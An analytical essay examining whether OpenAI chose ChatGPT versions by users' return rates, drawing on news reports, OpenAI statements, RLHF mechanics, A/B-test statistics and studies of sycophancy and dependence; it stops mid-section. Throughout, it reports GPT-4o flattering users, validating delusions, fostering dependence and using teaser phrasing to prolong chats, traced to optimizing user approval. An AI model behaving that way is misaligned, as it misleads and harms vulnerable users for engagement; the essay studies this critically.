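In a general statement of what it wants from ChatGPT, published on 4 August 2025, OpenAI said it did not aim to hold people's attention. It said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that ChatGPT worked. It justified tracking return visits by saying they show ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Experiments on return rates can help test that claim.

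In August, more than three months before the Times article appeared, OpenAI announced that it watched return visits. It presented them as a way of judging the product and did not say whether it also used them to judge candidate versions. The article added the employees' claim that OpenAI had looked at return rates when comparing versions of GPT-4o.

OpenAI's statement includes a commercial reason for caring. If ChatGPT helps people, the company wrote, they will want it to do more for them and will decide to subscribe "for the long haul". OpenAI sees no conflict between helping users and making money, because it expects people to keep paying only for something that helps them. Even if that is right, a return visit is good for OpenAI's business whether or not the previous visit helped the user.

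Later in the same post, OpenAI returned to the April update. It said that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving how it measured usefulness over the long term, "not just whether you liked the answer in the moment". In its first explanation of HH, it had also promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. It didn't say how it would measure long-term usefulness or satisfaction.

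Return rates are an obvious way to measure long-term satisfaction, since OpenAI had just described them as evidence of usefulness. The failure of HH may therefore have made the company rely on them more. That would be uncomfortable if the employees are right, since return rates had favoured HH too. But OpenAI could also use surveys, or ask people weeks later whether a piece of advice had worked out. The post doesn't connect its remark about return visits with its promise of better measurement.

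Later that month, Altman responded to the many users who wanted GPT-4o back after GPT-5 had replaced it. He wrote on Reddit that OpenAI would restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers and "watch usage to determine how long to support it" (Willison, 2025). In May 2026 the company likewise gave limited usage as a reason for retiring older models. These decisions concern when to drop an old model, and they depend on how many people choose it from a menu. They show that OpenAI is willing to decide which models to offer based on usage, but not that it chooses new versions by return rate.

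In its November investigation, the Times reported that OpenAI described its aim as "healthy engagement." Hannah Wong, OpenAI's spokesperson, told the reporters that the company was building ChatGPT to help users thrive and reach their goals. She then repeated the August sentence about return visits almost word for word, but left out the daily, weekly and monthly periods.

In her quoted reply, she neither confirms nor disputes what the four employees said about HH. Reporters normally put such claims to a company before publishing them and include any flat denial, so the lack of one is slight evidence that OpenAI did not contest the point. But the reporters may have quoted only part of her answer, and companies often decline to discuss internal tests even when a report about them is wrong.

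### OpenAI's rules and statements since late 2025

The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes a section called "No other objectives", which the company added in September. It forbids the model to pursue goals of its own beyond the instructions that apply to it, and gives revenue for OpenAI as an example of such a goal. In one sample conversation, a user on the free plan who is short of money asks about upgrading, and a model that follows the rule points out that the free plan may be enough.

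The section doesn't mention engagement or return visits. Its list of forbidden goals is open-ended, so a model that tried to lure people back for OpenAI's benefit would presumably still break the rule. But the rule applies to the model's goals in a conversation. If two candidate versions both followed it, OpenAI could still release the one that more people returned to.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, describes the section as a commitment to optimize responses for user benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This goes beyond the October wording by stating the company's own intentions in training. It is the closest OpenAI has come to a written rule against training ChatGPT to maximize engagement.

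OpenAI decides which time on the site counts as "non-beneficial", and it has already said that it treats return visits as a sign of usefulness. By that reasoning, a version that brings people back more often would count as beneficial, and choosing it would not break the commitment. In the same post, OpenAI pointed out that the Model Spec describes the model rather than the whole product, and that it doesn't set out every detail of how the company produces the behaviour it wants. The document doesn't cover how OpenAI chooses among finished candidates. OpenAI revised it again in August 2026, and the summary of the main changes covers teenagers, false premises and the limits of what a model can do, but doesn't mention engagement.

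Advertising gives OpenAI a new reason to want users to return. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026), OpenAI announced that it would test adverts below answers for adults in the United States on the free plan and the cheap Go plan. It promised that adverts would not influence the answers. It also wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT", and said that it put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

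This promise doesn't cover return visits either. Even a very short daily visit gives OpenAI a chance to show an advert. Before it had adverts, a free user who came back every day used the company's computing power and might one day subscribe. With adverts, the same visits can bring in money directly. That doesn't mean OpenAI has acted on the incentive, but the company could keep a promise about time spent and still choose its models by return rate, so the promise protects users less than it may appear to.

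According to its release notes, OpenAI changed GPT-5.3 Instant, then one of ChatGPT's main models, in March 2026 to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" such as "You'll never believe…". Such phrases invite another message, so a company trying to prolong conversations at any cost would have kept them. But Model Behavior had complained almost a year earlier that HH was too eager to keep people talking, and the update shows that a similar habit had got into a released model again.

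OpenAI also shortened the standard time that its model GPT-5.2 Thinking works on a question before answering. It did so in January because it had "observed users prefer faster responses", and again in February on the basis of testing. It said it sets these defaults through continuing experiments to find the best balance between speed and answer quality. So users' behaviour in experiments still helped decide how ChatGPT worked in 2026. OpenAI did not say whether it had inferred the preference from ratings, side-by-side choices or how often people came back.

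## What the Wall Street Journal and internal memos add

People who helped train GPT-4o told the Wall Street Journal that researchers showed ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers to their queries, then used the users' preferences to train updates to the model. This training comes before any A/B test of finished versions. Sam Schechner reported the trainers' account in a February 2026 article on GPT-4o's retirement, which Mint republished.

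Schechner didn't say how many people told the Journal this or what their jobs were, only that they were "involved in training". Such people should know what went into the training data. It's less clear that they would know why managers released one version rather than another, and they don't claim to in the article.

The article disclosed that the Journal's owner, News Corp, has a content-licensing partnership with OpenAI. The New York Times is suing OpenAI, so the two papers have opposite commercial interests in how the company looks. The partnership does not appear to have softened the Journal's article, which quotes a lawyer accusing OpenAI of knowing that its chatbot was killing people.

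### From a choice to a reward

Schechner did not explain how a user's choice changes the model. The usual method has four steps, and OpenAI may have used a variation on it:

1. A user asks a question and sees two answers side by side.
2. The user picks one. The company stores the question, both answers and the choice.
3. Engineers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict such choices. It gives every answer a score, and the answer with the higher score is the one it expects people to pick.
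4. The reward model's scores then serve as a reward signal in reinforcement learning, where the chatbot answers many other prompts.

In step 3 engineers commonly use a formula that turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that 50% of people will choose A. If A's score is 0.5 higher, it predicts about 62%. Engineers adjust the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

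In step 4, the reward model replaces users and applies what it learned from the recorded choices to prompts for which no one compared answers. If people picked the more flattering of two answers slightly more often when they asked about their poems, the chatbot may learn to flatter them about their business plans too.

Nothing in these steps involves a return visit. The company has its data whether or not that person ever opens ChatGPT again.

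The Journal's account suggests that the A/B test HH won may be weaker evidence of quality than it looked. OpenAI had said that it looks at side-by-side comparisons in such tests, and had named thumbs ratings as the reward signal it added in April. According to the Journal's sources, OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on comparisons. The Journal doesn't say which updates used them, so HH's training may not have included them. If it did, OpenAI partly trained HH to win comparisons and then counted users' preference for its responses in its favour. Return visits would have been a more independent check, since nobody is known to have trained on them, although flattery could have raised both return visits and users' preference for HH.

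### Do people choose flattery?

Schechner suggested that this training made GPT-4o good at engaging people, in an article that also called the model particularly prone to sycophancy. The research supports a more modest claim than that people pick flattery whenever someone offers it to them.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human choices between chatbot answers: Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF (which is unrelated to OpenAI's HH) and Community Alignment. The researchers graded how far each answer validated the user, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. The answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, the size of the effect differed between collections, and the largest margins often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate. The paper also cites earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, who found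 slightly more sycophancy in preferred answers than in rejected ones across four datasets.

None of these collections is OpenAI's own, and ChatGPT's users may choose differently. But if their choices were similar, they favoured flattery only slightly in each comparison. The question is how such a slight preference could produce a model as fawning as HH.

One possible answer is that training can exaggerate a small preference. Engineers often train a model to earn a high score while penalizing it for drifting from its earlier behaviour. Under that arrangement, the fully trained model's odds of giving a flattering answer rather than a frank one are

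$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{(s_{\text{flattering}} - s_{\text{frank}})/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that people choose the flattering answer 52% of the time, so that its score is 0.08 higher, and that the model originally gave the two answers equally often. These numbers are invented.

| Penalty for drifting ($\beta$) | Flattering answers after training |
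|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 0.1 | 69% |
| 0.02 | 98% |

Users' preference for flattery is the same in every row. With a strong penalty, the model flatters users about as often as they chose flattery, but with a weak penalty it almost always flatters them. OpenAI has not published its settings, but it said the April changes had weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy, which would have had an effect similar to weakening the penalty.

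It may also matter who makes the choice. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, quoted OpenAI co-founder John Schulman as saying that sycophancy "probably results when you have the same person doing the prompting and labeling", a question he called understudied. Someone comparing two responses to their own plan has a personal stake that a stranger wouldn't have. According to the Journal, ChatGPT users were comparing answers to their own queries, which is the arrangement Schulman was worried about.

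OpenAI has since paid contractors to do some of this judging. In September 2026 the technology site 404 Media reported that the company was recruiting hundreds of them to read real ChatGPT conversations and to rate and criticize the replies. According to The Insider's Russian summary of that report, *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, internal documents show the contractors learning to steer ChatGPT away from excessive agreeableness and from presenting itself as human. The documents don't identify the model or show how much weight OpenAI gives the contractors' ratings relative to users' own choices, but they do show that OpenAI was using human judgments other than users' reactions.

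### The credit for ChatGPT's growth

The Journal's sources also said that people inside OpenAI credited GPT-4o with helping to produce big jumps in ChatGPT's daily active users in 2024 and 2025. This is evidence of what staff believed, and the belief may have made them reluctant to change the model's manner if they thought it had brought in millions of people.

It is harder to say whether they were right. Willison (2025) quoted Turley's announcement that in early August 2025 ChatGPT was on track for 700 million weekly users, up from 500 million at the end of March and four times as many as a year earlier. GPT-4o was the default model throughout those four months, and for nearly all of them the version was GG. So the number of users grew by 40% while the default model was a flattering one.

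But no group of users had a different default model during those months for comparison. ChatGPT was already growing fast, and with a franker model it might have reached 650 million users, or 750 million. In March 2025 OpenAI also gave GPT-4o an image generator that became hugely popular, so staff who credited GPT-4o with a jump in users could have meant the images rather than the way it talked. The Journal's sources did not describe any test that separated GG's contribution from other causes of growth.

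### Where the two newspapers agree

The Times and the Journal describe different stages of ChatGPT's development. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that OpenAI compared finished versions of GPT-4o and that people came back to HH more often. The Journal's sources described how the versions were made, and the signal they named was users' choice between two answers. Both articles describe a company letting users' behaviour shape its chatbot, but the Journal's doesn't confirm the Times's account because it doesn't establish whether OpenAI ever looked at return rates when choosing a version.

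The Times and Journal accounts support each other on the cause of the flattery. The Times reported that HH's training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The Journal's account of millions of comparisons describes how this could happen, and suggests that OpenAI was relying on users' approval well before the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data of April 2025.

The Journal also reported that OpenAI rolled back to a March version, which was still sycophantic. This matches what the Times wrote about GG and counts against the claim that the company went back to the November 2024 version. But the Journal gave no source for this, and its article came out more than two months after the Times investigation, so it could have been repeating the Times.

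The Times claimed without attribution that a series of updates had increased use of ChatGPT. The Journal's sources at least show that people at OpenAI thought so too. Both papers relied on anonymous OpenAI staff and may have talked to some of the same people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the sources were known to be separate.

### Code Orange

Turley declared the "Code Orange" of October 2025 in a message to all employees. He wrote that OpenAI was facing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to the memo that set the goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

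The four employees behind this account could have read the message on Slack, so their account is better evidence than most of what the Times reported about HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries didn't say whether they had seen the linked memo or only heard about it, and they didn't quote it.

The Times put ChatGPT's audience at 800 million people a week. If they each used it on an average of 3.5 days out of seven, a figure invented for this example, ChatGPT would have 400 million users on a typical day, and the goal of a 5% rise would mean reaching 420 million. OpenAI could get there by attracting 40 million more weekly users with the same habits, or by having each of the existing 800 million come back for one extra day about every six weeks. Only the second route requires a higher return rate, and the reporters did not say whether OpenAI preferred one.

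Neither route requires a new model. But Turley had complained about how the chatbot came across, and that version was less validating than GPT-4o. Anyone choosing between two candidates that autumn with the goal in mind had a reason to prefer the warmer one. This is the most direct link between any reported memo and the choice of a version, but it shows only a motive, and no employee described OpenAI picking a model to meet the target.

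A count of daily users also doesn't distinguish between a person who opens ChatGPT because it has become their only friend and a teacher planning a lesson. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI's safety staff analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.15% of users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million users, that is 1.2 million people.

### Code red

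People who spoke to Bloomberg for *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) said Altman went further on Monday 1 December 2025, when he declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, asked for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT, and delayed work on other projects, including AI agents and advertising. Oreskovic (2025), an editor at Fortune, explained that red is the highest of OpenAI's three alert levels and that the threat was Google, with its new Gemini model.

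The published accounts of what Altman wanted improved are piecemeal. AP, citing the Journal, listed speed, reliability and personalization. Bloomberg wrote that he did not say exactly which fixes should come first. Both could be right if he named broad areas and left the details to others. In *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, on the technology site Futurism, Tangermann wrote that another Journal article reported Altman had called for "better use of user signals" and had written that OpenAI should be "at the top of things like LM arena".

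LM Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, is a public leaderboard. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine each model's rank. *From Preference Data to Personalization* found a mild and uneven tendency to favor validation in these votes, among other collections. To climb the leaderboard, a company needs answers that voters prefer immediately, so this part of the memo has less to do with return rates than the Code Orange goal does.

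"User signals" is vaguer. OpenAI had used thumbs data in training, and the Journal's sources had described choices between answers, so Altman may have meant either of these, or return visits. Tangermann took the phrase to mean that OpenAI would rely on users' feedback instead of human professionals, and would accept more sycophancy in exchange for engagement. That goes well beyond the words he quoted. "Better use" might mean giving users' reactions more weight, but it might also mean correcting the signals for flattery, since OpenAI had blamed an embarrassing failure on short-term feedback. OpenAI also later hired contractors to discourage flattery, which doesn't fit the idea that it had given up on human reviewers.

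OpenAI executives later played down the alert. Brad Lightcap, then the chief operating officer, called it "a way of forcing company focus" at a conference covered by Fortune (2025). Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told Bloomberg that the company had done the same thing before when it wanted everyone to concentrate on one topic (*OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025). Both had an interest in making the alert sound routine, but they confirmed it on the record, so the evidence that it happened doesn't depend on leaks.

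Altman put off advertising, a new source of income, to improve ChatGPT, which makes the decision harder to explain by money alone. But he may have expected adverts to be worth more once more people were using ChatGPT, and OpenAI announced its advertising test the following month.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company's stated reasons were that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now had improvements inspired by GPT-4o's fans, including controls for warmth and enthusiasm.

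The Journal reported another reason, which OpenAI's notice did not mention. People briefed on the decision told Schechner that OpenAI officials had said in internal meetings that they were scrapping GPT-4o partly because they found its potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move people to safer models. Altman had come close to saying this in a public question session the previous October, when he said that some users loved GPT-4o and that it was causing others "harm that they really didn't want". He also promised then that paying adults would keep it, at least for the time being.

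The 0.1% figure makes GPT-4o look less popular than it may have been. Schechner pointed out that only people paying at least $20 a month could use it, and they had to select it from a submenu for every new chat. Most of ChatGPT's users couldn't choose it, but they still count in the total. If one user in twenty had access, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose it. Even 0.1% could amount to hundreds of thousands of people, many of them devoted. More than 20,000 signed petitions about the retirement, and Fortune (2026) quoted one who wrote that only GPT-4o had made them feel loved.

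People who went through a submenu to use GPT-4o for each conversation, months after OpenAI had changed the default, were probably coming back very often. GPT-4o could therefore have had the highest return rate of any model in ChatGPT in its final weeks while accounting for a tiny part of the company's traffic. OpenAI cited the traffic but published no return rate for GPT-4o or the models that replaced it.

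If the Journal's sources are right, OpenAI gave up GPT-4o partly for safety, even though its own staff credited the model with growth. That is limited evidence against the view that the company always puts usage first, because by then it could drop GPT-4o and still keep nearly all of its users. In August 2025, when many more people were attached to the model, OpenAI tried to remove it but brought it back for paying subscribers after they protested.

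OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that GPT-4o also remained on sale to outside programmers, who could build companion apps on it. This could still fit the safety explanation, because programmers could buy older, dated versions of GPT-4o, which may have lacked the manner that people became attached to in ChatGPT. The officials had also called harm only part of the reason, and low use would have been a good enough reason to remove the model from ChatGPT's menu.

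## What a comparison of return rates can and cannot show

A return rate measures how many people came back to a chatbot, not what it did for them. People still using GPT-4o in its last weeks probably came back to it very often, yet OpenAI officials reportedly thought its potential for harm was hard to contain. A well-run comparison does reliably measure how many people return, and people who run experiments on websites have a good argument for caring about that.

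### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose 100,000 people use version A on a Monday and another 100,000, assigned at random, use version B. On Tuesday, 40,000 people come back to A and 41,000 to B. The next-day return rates are 40% and 41%, so B leads by one percentage point.

Some of that lead could be luck, since one group may happen to include more people who would have come back anyway. The standard error gives the typical size of such luck:

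$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)}{n} + \frac{p_B(1-p_B)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60 + 0.41 \times 0.59}{100{,}000}} \approx 0.0022$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the two return rates and $n$ is the number of people in each group. The standard error is about 0.22 percentage points. The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the measured difference, from about 0.6 to 1.4 points. Zero is well outside that range, so B almost certainly brings more people back the next day than A. On a product with 400 million users a day, one point would mean four million more people returning the next day.

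With only 10,000 people in each group, the same one-point lead would have a standard error of 0.69 points and an interval from about −0.4 to 2.4. The company couldn't then rule out that B was slightly worse than A.

### Why people came back

One of the extra 1,000 people may have fixed a spreadsheet on Monday and brought another on Tuesday. Others may have been curious about the chatbot's new personality, wanted more praise for their novel, or begun to feel that they couldn't get through the day without the chatbot. Each of them adds one to the count. B's return rate would be 41.0% whether all 1,000 came back with new spreadsheets, which would make B the better product, or all 1,000 had become dependent on it, which would probably make it the worse one.

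OpenAI couldn't identify the 1,000 and ask them, because each person used only one version and nobody knows which of the 41,000 would not have returned if given A. The 1,000 is also a net figure, so B might have attracted 3,000 people with its warmth and driven away 2,000 who found it cloying.

Candidate versions often differ in several ways at once, which makes it even harder to tell why one won. If HH did bring people back, its better memory might have done so while its flattery drove users away. To separate the effects of three such changes completely, OpenAI would have to test eight versions, one for each combination.

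In a talk, Kohavi (2016), who ran online experiments at Microsoft, illustrated the problem with James Lind's trial of scurvy treatments. Lind gave each of six pairs of sailors a different remedy, and the two who got oranges and lemons recovered. But he didn't understand why, and he later treated patients with lemon juice he had concentrated by heating, which destroyed the vitamin C. A company that knows only that HH won could similarly carry the flattery into its next update and drop whatever had helped.

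### Harm to a small number of people

After GPT-5's release, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to the Times article that the Khaleej Times reprinted. That is about seven people in a group of 10,000. Suppose three of the seven would return to version A the next day, but all seven would return to version B because it agrees with their delusions. Those four extra people would raise B's return rate by 0.04 points, which is too small to notice with a standard error of 0.69 points and would count in B's favour even if someone noticed it.

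A bigger test does not solve this, because the roughly 70 such people in a group of 100,000 would still be 0.07% of it and would still change the return rate by 0.04 points. Counting the signs of illness directly works much better. If B doubled them, the number would go from seven to 14 in a group of 10,000, which could easily be chance, but from 70 to 140 in a group of 100,000, which would stand out clearly. So OpenAI could detect a rare harm in a large A/B test if it looked for it. According to the Times, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress in the spring of 2025.

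The 0.07% estimate comes from a period when the default model was less validating than GPT-4o, and it doesn't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's symptoms. Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI might be understating the risk, since studies have suggested that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. In a group of 10,000, that would be 500 to 1,500 people. If flattery brought back an extra 150 of those 1,500, B's return rate would rise by 1.5 points, which would be big enough to see and would look like a success.

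*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to expect averages to mislead here. In OpenAI's part of its joint study with the MIT Media Lab, researchers ran automated classifiers over more than three million conversations to look for signs such as loneliness or dependence. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of those signs. The researchers also compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's voice mode with "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. The power users' conversations contained more emotional signs, but the two groups gave broadly similar answers to a survey, which 4,076 people completed. The survey was voluntary, so people in trouble may have skipped it. Even if OpenAI had surveyed the users in its A/B tests, it might have learned little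 about the few it most needed to hear from.

### The best of several versions

The winner of an A/B test with several candidates usually looks better than it is, because the version that comes first has probably been lucky as well as good. The size of this effect depends on how much the candidates really differ and how precisely the company measures them. If five candidates have true return rates that vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and each measurement has a standard error of $s$, then on average the winner's lead over the typical candidate is

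$$\text{apparent lead} = 1.16\sqrt{\sigma^2 + s^2} \qquad \text{true lead} = 1.16\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + s^2}}$$

On average, the highest of five random draws from a bell curve is 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose the true return rates are around 40% and $\sigma$ is 0.3 percentage points, another invented number.

| People using each version | Winner's apparent lead | Winner's true lead |
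|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.67 points | 0.18 points |
| 100,000 | 0.39 points | 0.31 points |

Luck accounts for almost three quarters of the lead in the smaller test and about a fifth in the larger one. The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on new people. OpenAI has not disclosed whether it did this with HH.

Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) explain in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* why the people in a comparison should be new. Their team at Microsoft once used a larger sample to repeat an experiment with surprising results, and many of the effects disappeared. They traced such failures to earlier experiments that were still affecting the same users. In one case, a difference in visits lasted into the third week after a 47-day experiment ended. A chatbot may be even more prone to this because a new version can read some of what the previous one wrote in the conversation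 history.

They also warned against trusting the first few days. In a 21-day experiment on a change with no effect, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the range where the final result would normally lie. They treated a week as the minimum length for an experiment because people behave differently on different days. For a chatbot that many people use at work, the return rate from Friday to Saturday could be very different from the rate from Monday to Tuesday.

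### The case for counting return visits

Kohavi and colleagues still wanted Microsoft to judge its search engine, Bing, largely by how often people came back. They began with an experiment in which a bug made Bing show some users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again to find what they wanted and the adverts looked more relevant beside such bad results. If Microsoft had judged the experiment by those two measures, it would have concluded that it should make Bing worse.

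The researchers split the number of queries in a month into three parts:

$$\frac{\text{queries}}{\text{month}} = \frac{\text{users}}{\text{month}} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}$$

A session ends after 30 minutes without activity. The design of an experiment fixes the number of users in each group, so that number can't show whether a version is better. Queries per session should go down if people find answers faster, provided they haven't simply given up. That leaves sessions per user, which Kohavi and colleagues called the key metric to increase, because "satisfied users will come more". They offered some support for this link, reporting that after another bug gave people a really bad experience, those people's use of Bing had not fully recovered three months later.

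This is the best argument for OpenAI's claim that people return to ChatGPT because it is useful. It is also a reason not to judge a chatbot by messages per visit or conversation length. A chatbot that answers badly may get more messages per visit, just as Bing got more queries, and a company that rewarded long conversations would be repeating Bing's mistake. Sessions per user differs slightly from a daily return rate, since three visits in one day count as three sessions but only one return. But both measures rest on the assumption that people don't keep going back to something that wastes their time.

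The idea applies well to much of what people do with ChatGPT, but less well to advice. A programmer who gets broken code finds out when it fails to run, and may try a competitor the next day. Someone who hears that they were right to stop speaking to their sister can't test the answer that way. They may come back because they felt helped, even if the advice did them no good.

People also use a search engine such as Bing to get somewhere else, while they may come to a chatbot for the conversation itself. A chatbot can therefore raise its return rate without giving better answers, and flattering users is an easy way to do it. Kohavi and colleagues warned against any measure that a company can easily improve by doing something clearly wrong. Return visits may fail that test for a chatbot that people confide in, even though they passed it for search.

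### Experiments that observed people returning

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy*, tested a chatbot's manner on people who were free to stop using it. In an 18-day trial, they randomly assigned 4,865 new users of Agnes AI, a chatbot platform based in Singapore, to a warm and empathetic persona and 4,721 others to a concise and neutral one. Both personas ran on the same model with the same abilities, so only their manner differed.

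The group with the warm persona had 8.1% more sessions, spent 10.6% more time and exchanged 24.2% more rounds of messages. As at Bing, a new session began after 30 minutes of inactivity, so someone who came back after lunch counted as returning. The effect on next-day return could be smaller. One researcher is affiliated with Singapore Sapiens Technology, which appears to be the company behind Agnes, although the company had no obvious interest in this result.

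The researchers also grouped people by their opening message, which each person wrote before seeing either persona. The table shows the warm persona's effect on each group.

| What the person first wanted | Message rounds in first session | Files made in first session | Number of later sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| To get a task done | No clear effect | No clear effect | +12.2% |
| To socialize | +16.0% | No clear effect | +49.4% |
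| To learn something | +15.9% | +18.7% | No clear effect |

The overall rise of 8.1% therefore included a very large effect on people who had come to talk. If ChatGPT's users react similarly, a small gain in its overall return rate could come mainly from people who use it for company. OpenAI could check this by splitting its results the same way.

Some of the findings support the argument that return rates reflect value to users. In later sessions the warm persona increased the number of files and other outputs in all three groups, so people were not only chatting. But making more images or reports does not prove that anyone was better off, and Li and colleagues concluded that companies should measure conversation and output separately. A warm chatbot is also not necessarily sycophantic, just as an affectionate friend can still point out that a business plan won't work.

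An older experiment shows how much results for return visits and conversation length can differ. Irvine and colleagues gave users of the Chai app a chatbot that picked its replies with one of three scoring models. The first favoured replies after which people tended to keep talking, the second favoured replies that people did not ask the chatbot to rewrite, and the third favoured replies that met both conditions. They compared each version with the same chatbot without a scoring model.

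| What the scoring model favoured | Change in conversation length | Change in retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| People keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| No request for a rewrite | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The chatbot that avoided replies people wanted to replace increased retention about twice as much as the one that kept people talking, even though it barely lengthened conversations. This suggests that people came back partly because the replies were good, which again supports using return rates. The margins of error on the retention figures are about 4.5 points either way, so the gap between the first two is uncertain. The paper also seems unfinished, with the letter X in place of some numbers. Chai's users in 2023 wanted entertainment from fictional characters, and the model they used was far weaker than GPT-4o.

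Both experiments also bear on whether people return out of curiosity about something new. At Chai, the gain in retention kept growing over the thirty days, and on Agnes, the warm persona's effect on the number of sessions was larger later in the trial. Kohavi and colleagues had found that most suspected novelty effects on Microsoft's sites were statistical illusions, and they found no experiment in which a clear gain had turned into a clear loss because novelty wore off. These findings weaken novelty as an explanation of HH's reported result, though HH's flattery was extreme and people may tire of that faster than of ordinary warmth. A next-day comparison may even have understated how strongly HH would draw people back over a month.

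### Saying that you would return

The best-known evidence on sycophancy and return comes from questionnaires. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, people read about a dispute, imagined being in it, and then saw a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

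People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt more justified and were less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated its answers as better and said they were more likely to use it again for similar questions. In the live experiment, their average rating of that likelihood was about 0.6 points higher on a seven-point scale, or 13%. Participants often called the sycophantic chatbot objective, fair or honest, so many probably could not tell that they were getting flattery instead of advice. These results are direct evidence against treating a return visit as proof of good advice.

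The experiments are weaker evidence about actual return visits. People answered the question minutes after a single conversation, and nobody checked whether they came back. Someone who says they would use a chatbot again may forget about it by the next day. The paper's summary claims that sycophancy "drives engagement", but the experiments measured what people said they would do. Stanford University (2026), where most of the researchers worked, was more careful in its own account, writing that participants "indicated" they were more likely to return.

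The researchers also compared two extremes, using GPT-4o for both chatbots but giving them opposite instructions. According to an earlier preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), they told the sycophantic chatbot to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They didn't include a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as agreement. Some of the 13% may therefore come from people who disliked being told off, not from people who liked being flattered. In April 2025, OpenAI was choosing between versions that probably all flattered people to some degree, and the difference between two of those would be much smaller.

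### Trials that told people to return

Other trials lasted for weeks, but the researchers decided how often people used the chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) describes the joint OpenAI and MIT trial, in which 981 people had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open topics. A daily return rate would be meaningless in such a trial because participants were required to come back every day.

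Participants could still choose how long to use the chatbot each day. They averaged 5.3 minutes, with individual averages ranging from one minute to almost 28. Those with the engaging voice averaged 6.2 minutes, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. By the end, people who had spent more time each day were lonelier, socialized less and were more dependent on the chatbot, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier scores. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and heavy use may not have been the cause. But if heavy users are also the most likely to come back without being told to, a company that measures satisfaction by return rates would count some of its loneliest users as its most satisfied.

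*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) raises a different problem with treating a return visit as a judgment of the product. It concerns a 28-day ChatGPT trial with the same design as the one described above, and probably the same trial. For a series of scenarios, participants said whether they would turn to an AI and whether they would turn to a human. The rest of the title states the conclusion, that AI support "shifts preferences even when it is not" chosen. If using a chatbot changes whom people want to talk to, some of them may return out of a habit formed on earlier visits.

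*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports a trial that included a neutral chatbot, which Cheng and colleagues had lacked. Researchers randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal decisions, many of them unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Each week the researchers asked participants how far they preferred AI to humans for personal advice. If the title is right and sycophantic AI makes other people seem like hard work, a return rate would not measure that harm and might rise because of it.

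None of these experiments randomly assigned people to a flattering chatbot and then observed whether they chose to come back. The A/B test of HH may have been the largest experiment of that kind, but OpenAI has not published the results.

### How much one choice can change a model

Choosing among a few finished versions exerts little optimization pressure. In other words, it can't push a model very far towards whatever would maximize its return rate. One way to see this is to count bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. Approving or rejecting a single candidate supplies one bit, and picking the best of five supplies at most

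$$\log_2 5 \approx 2.3 \text{ bits}$$

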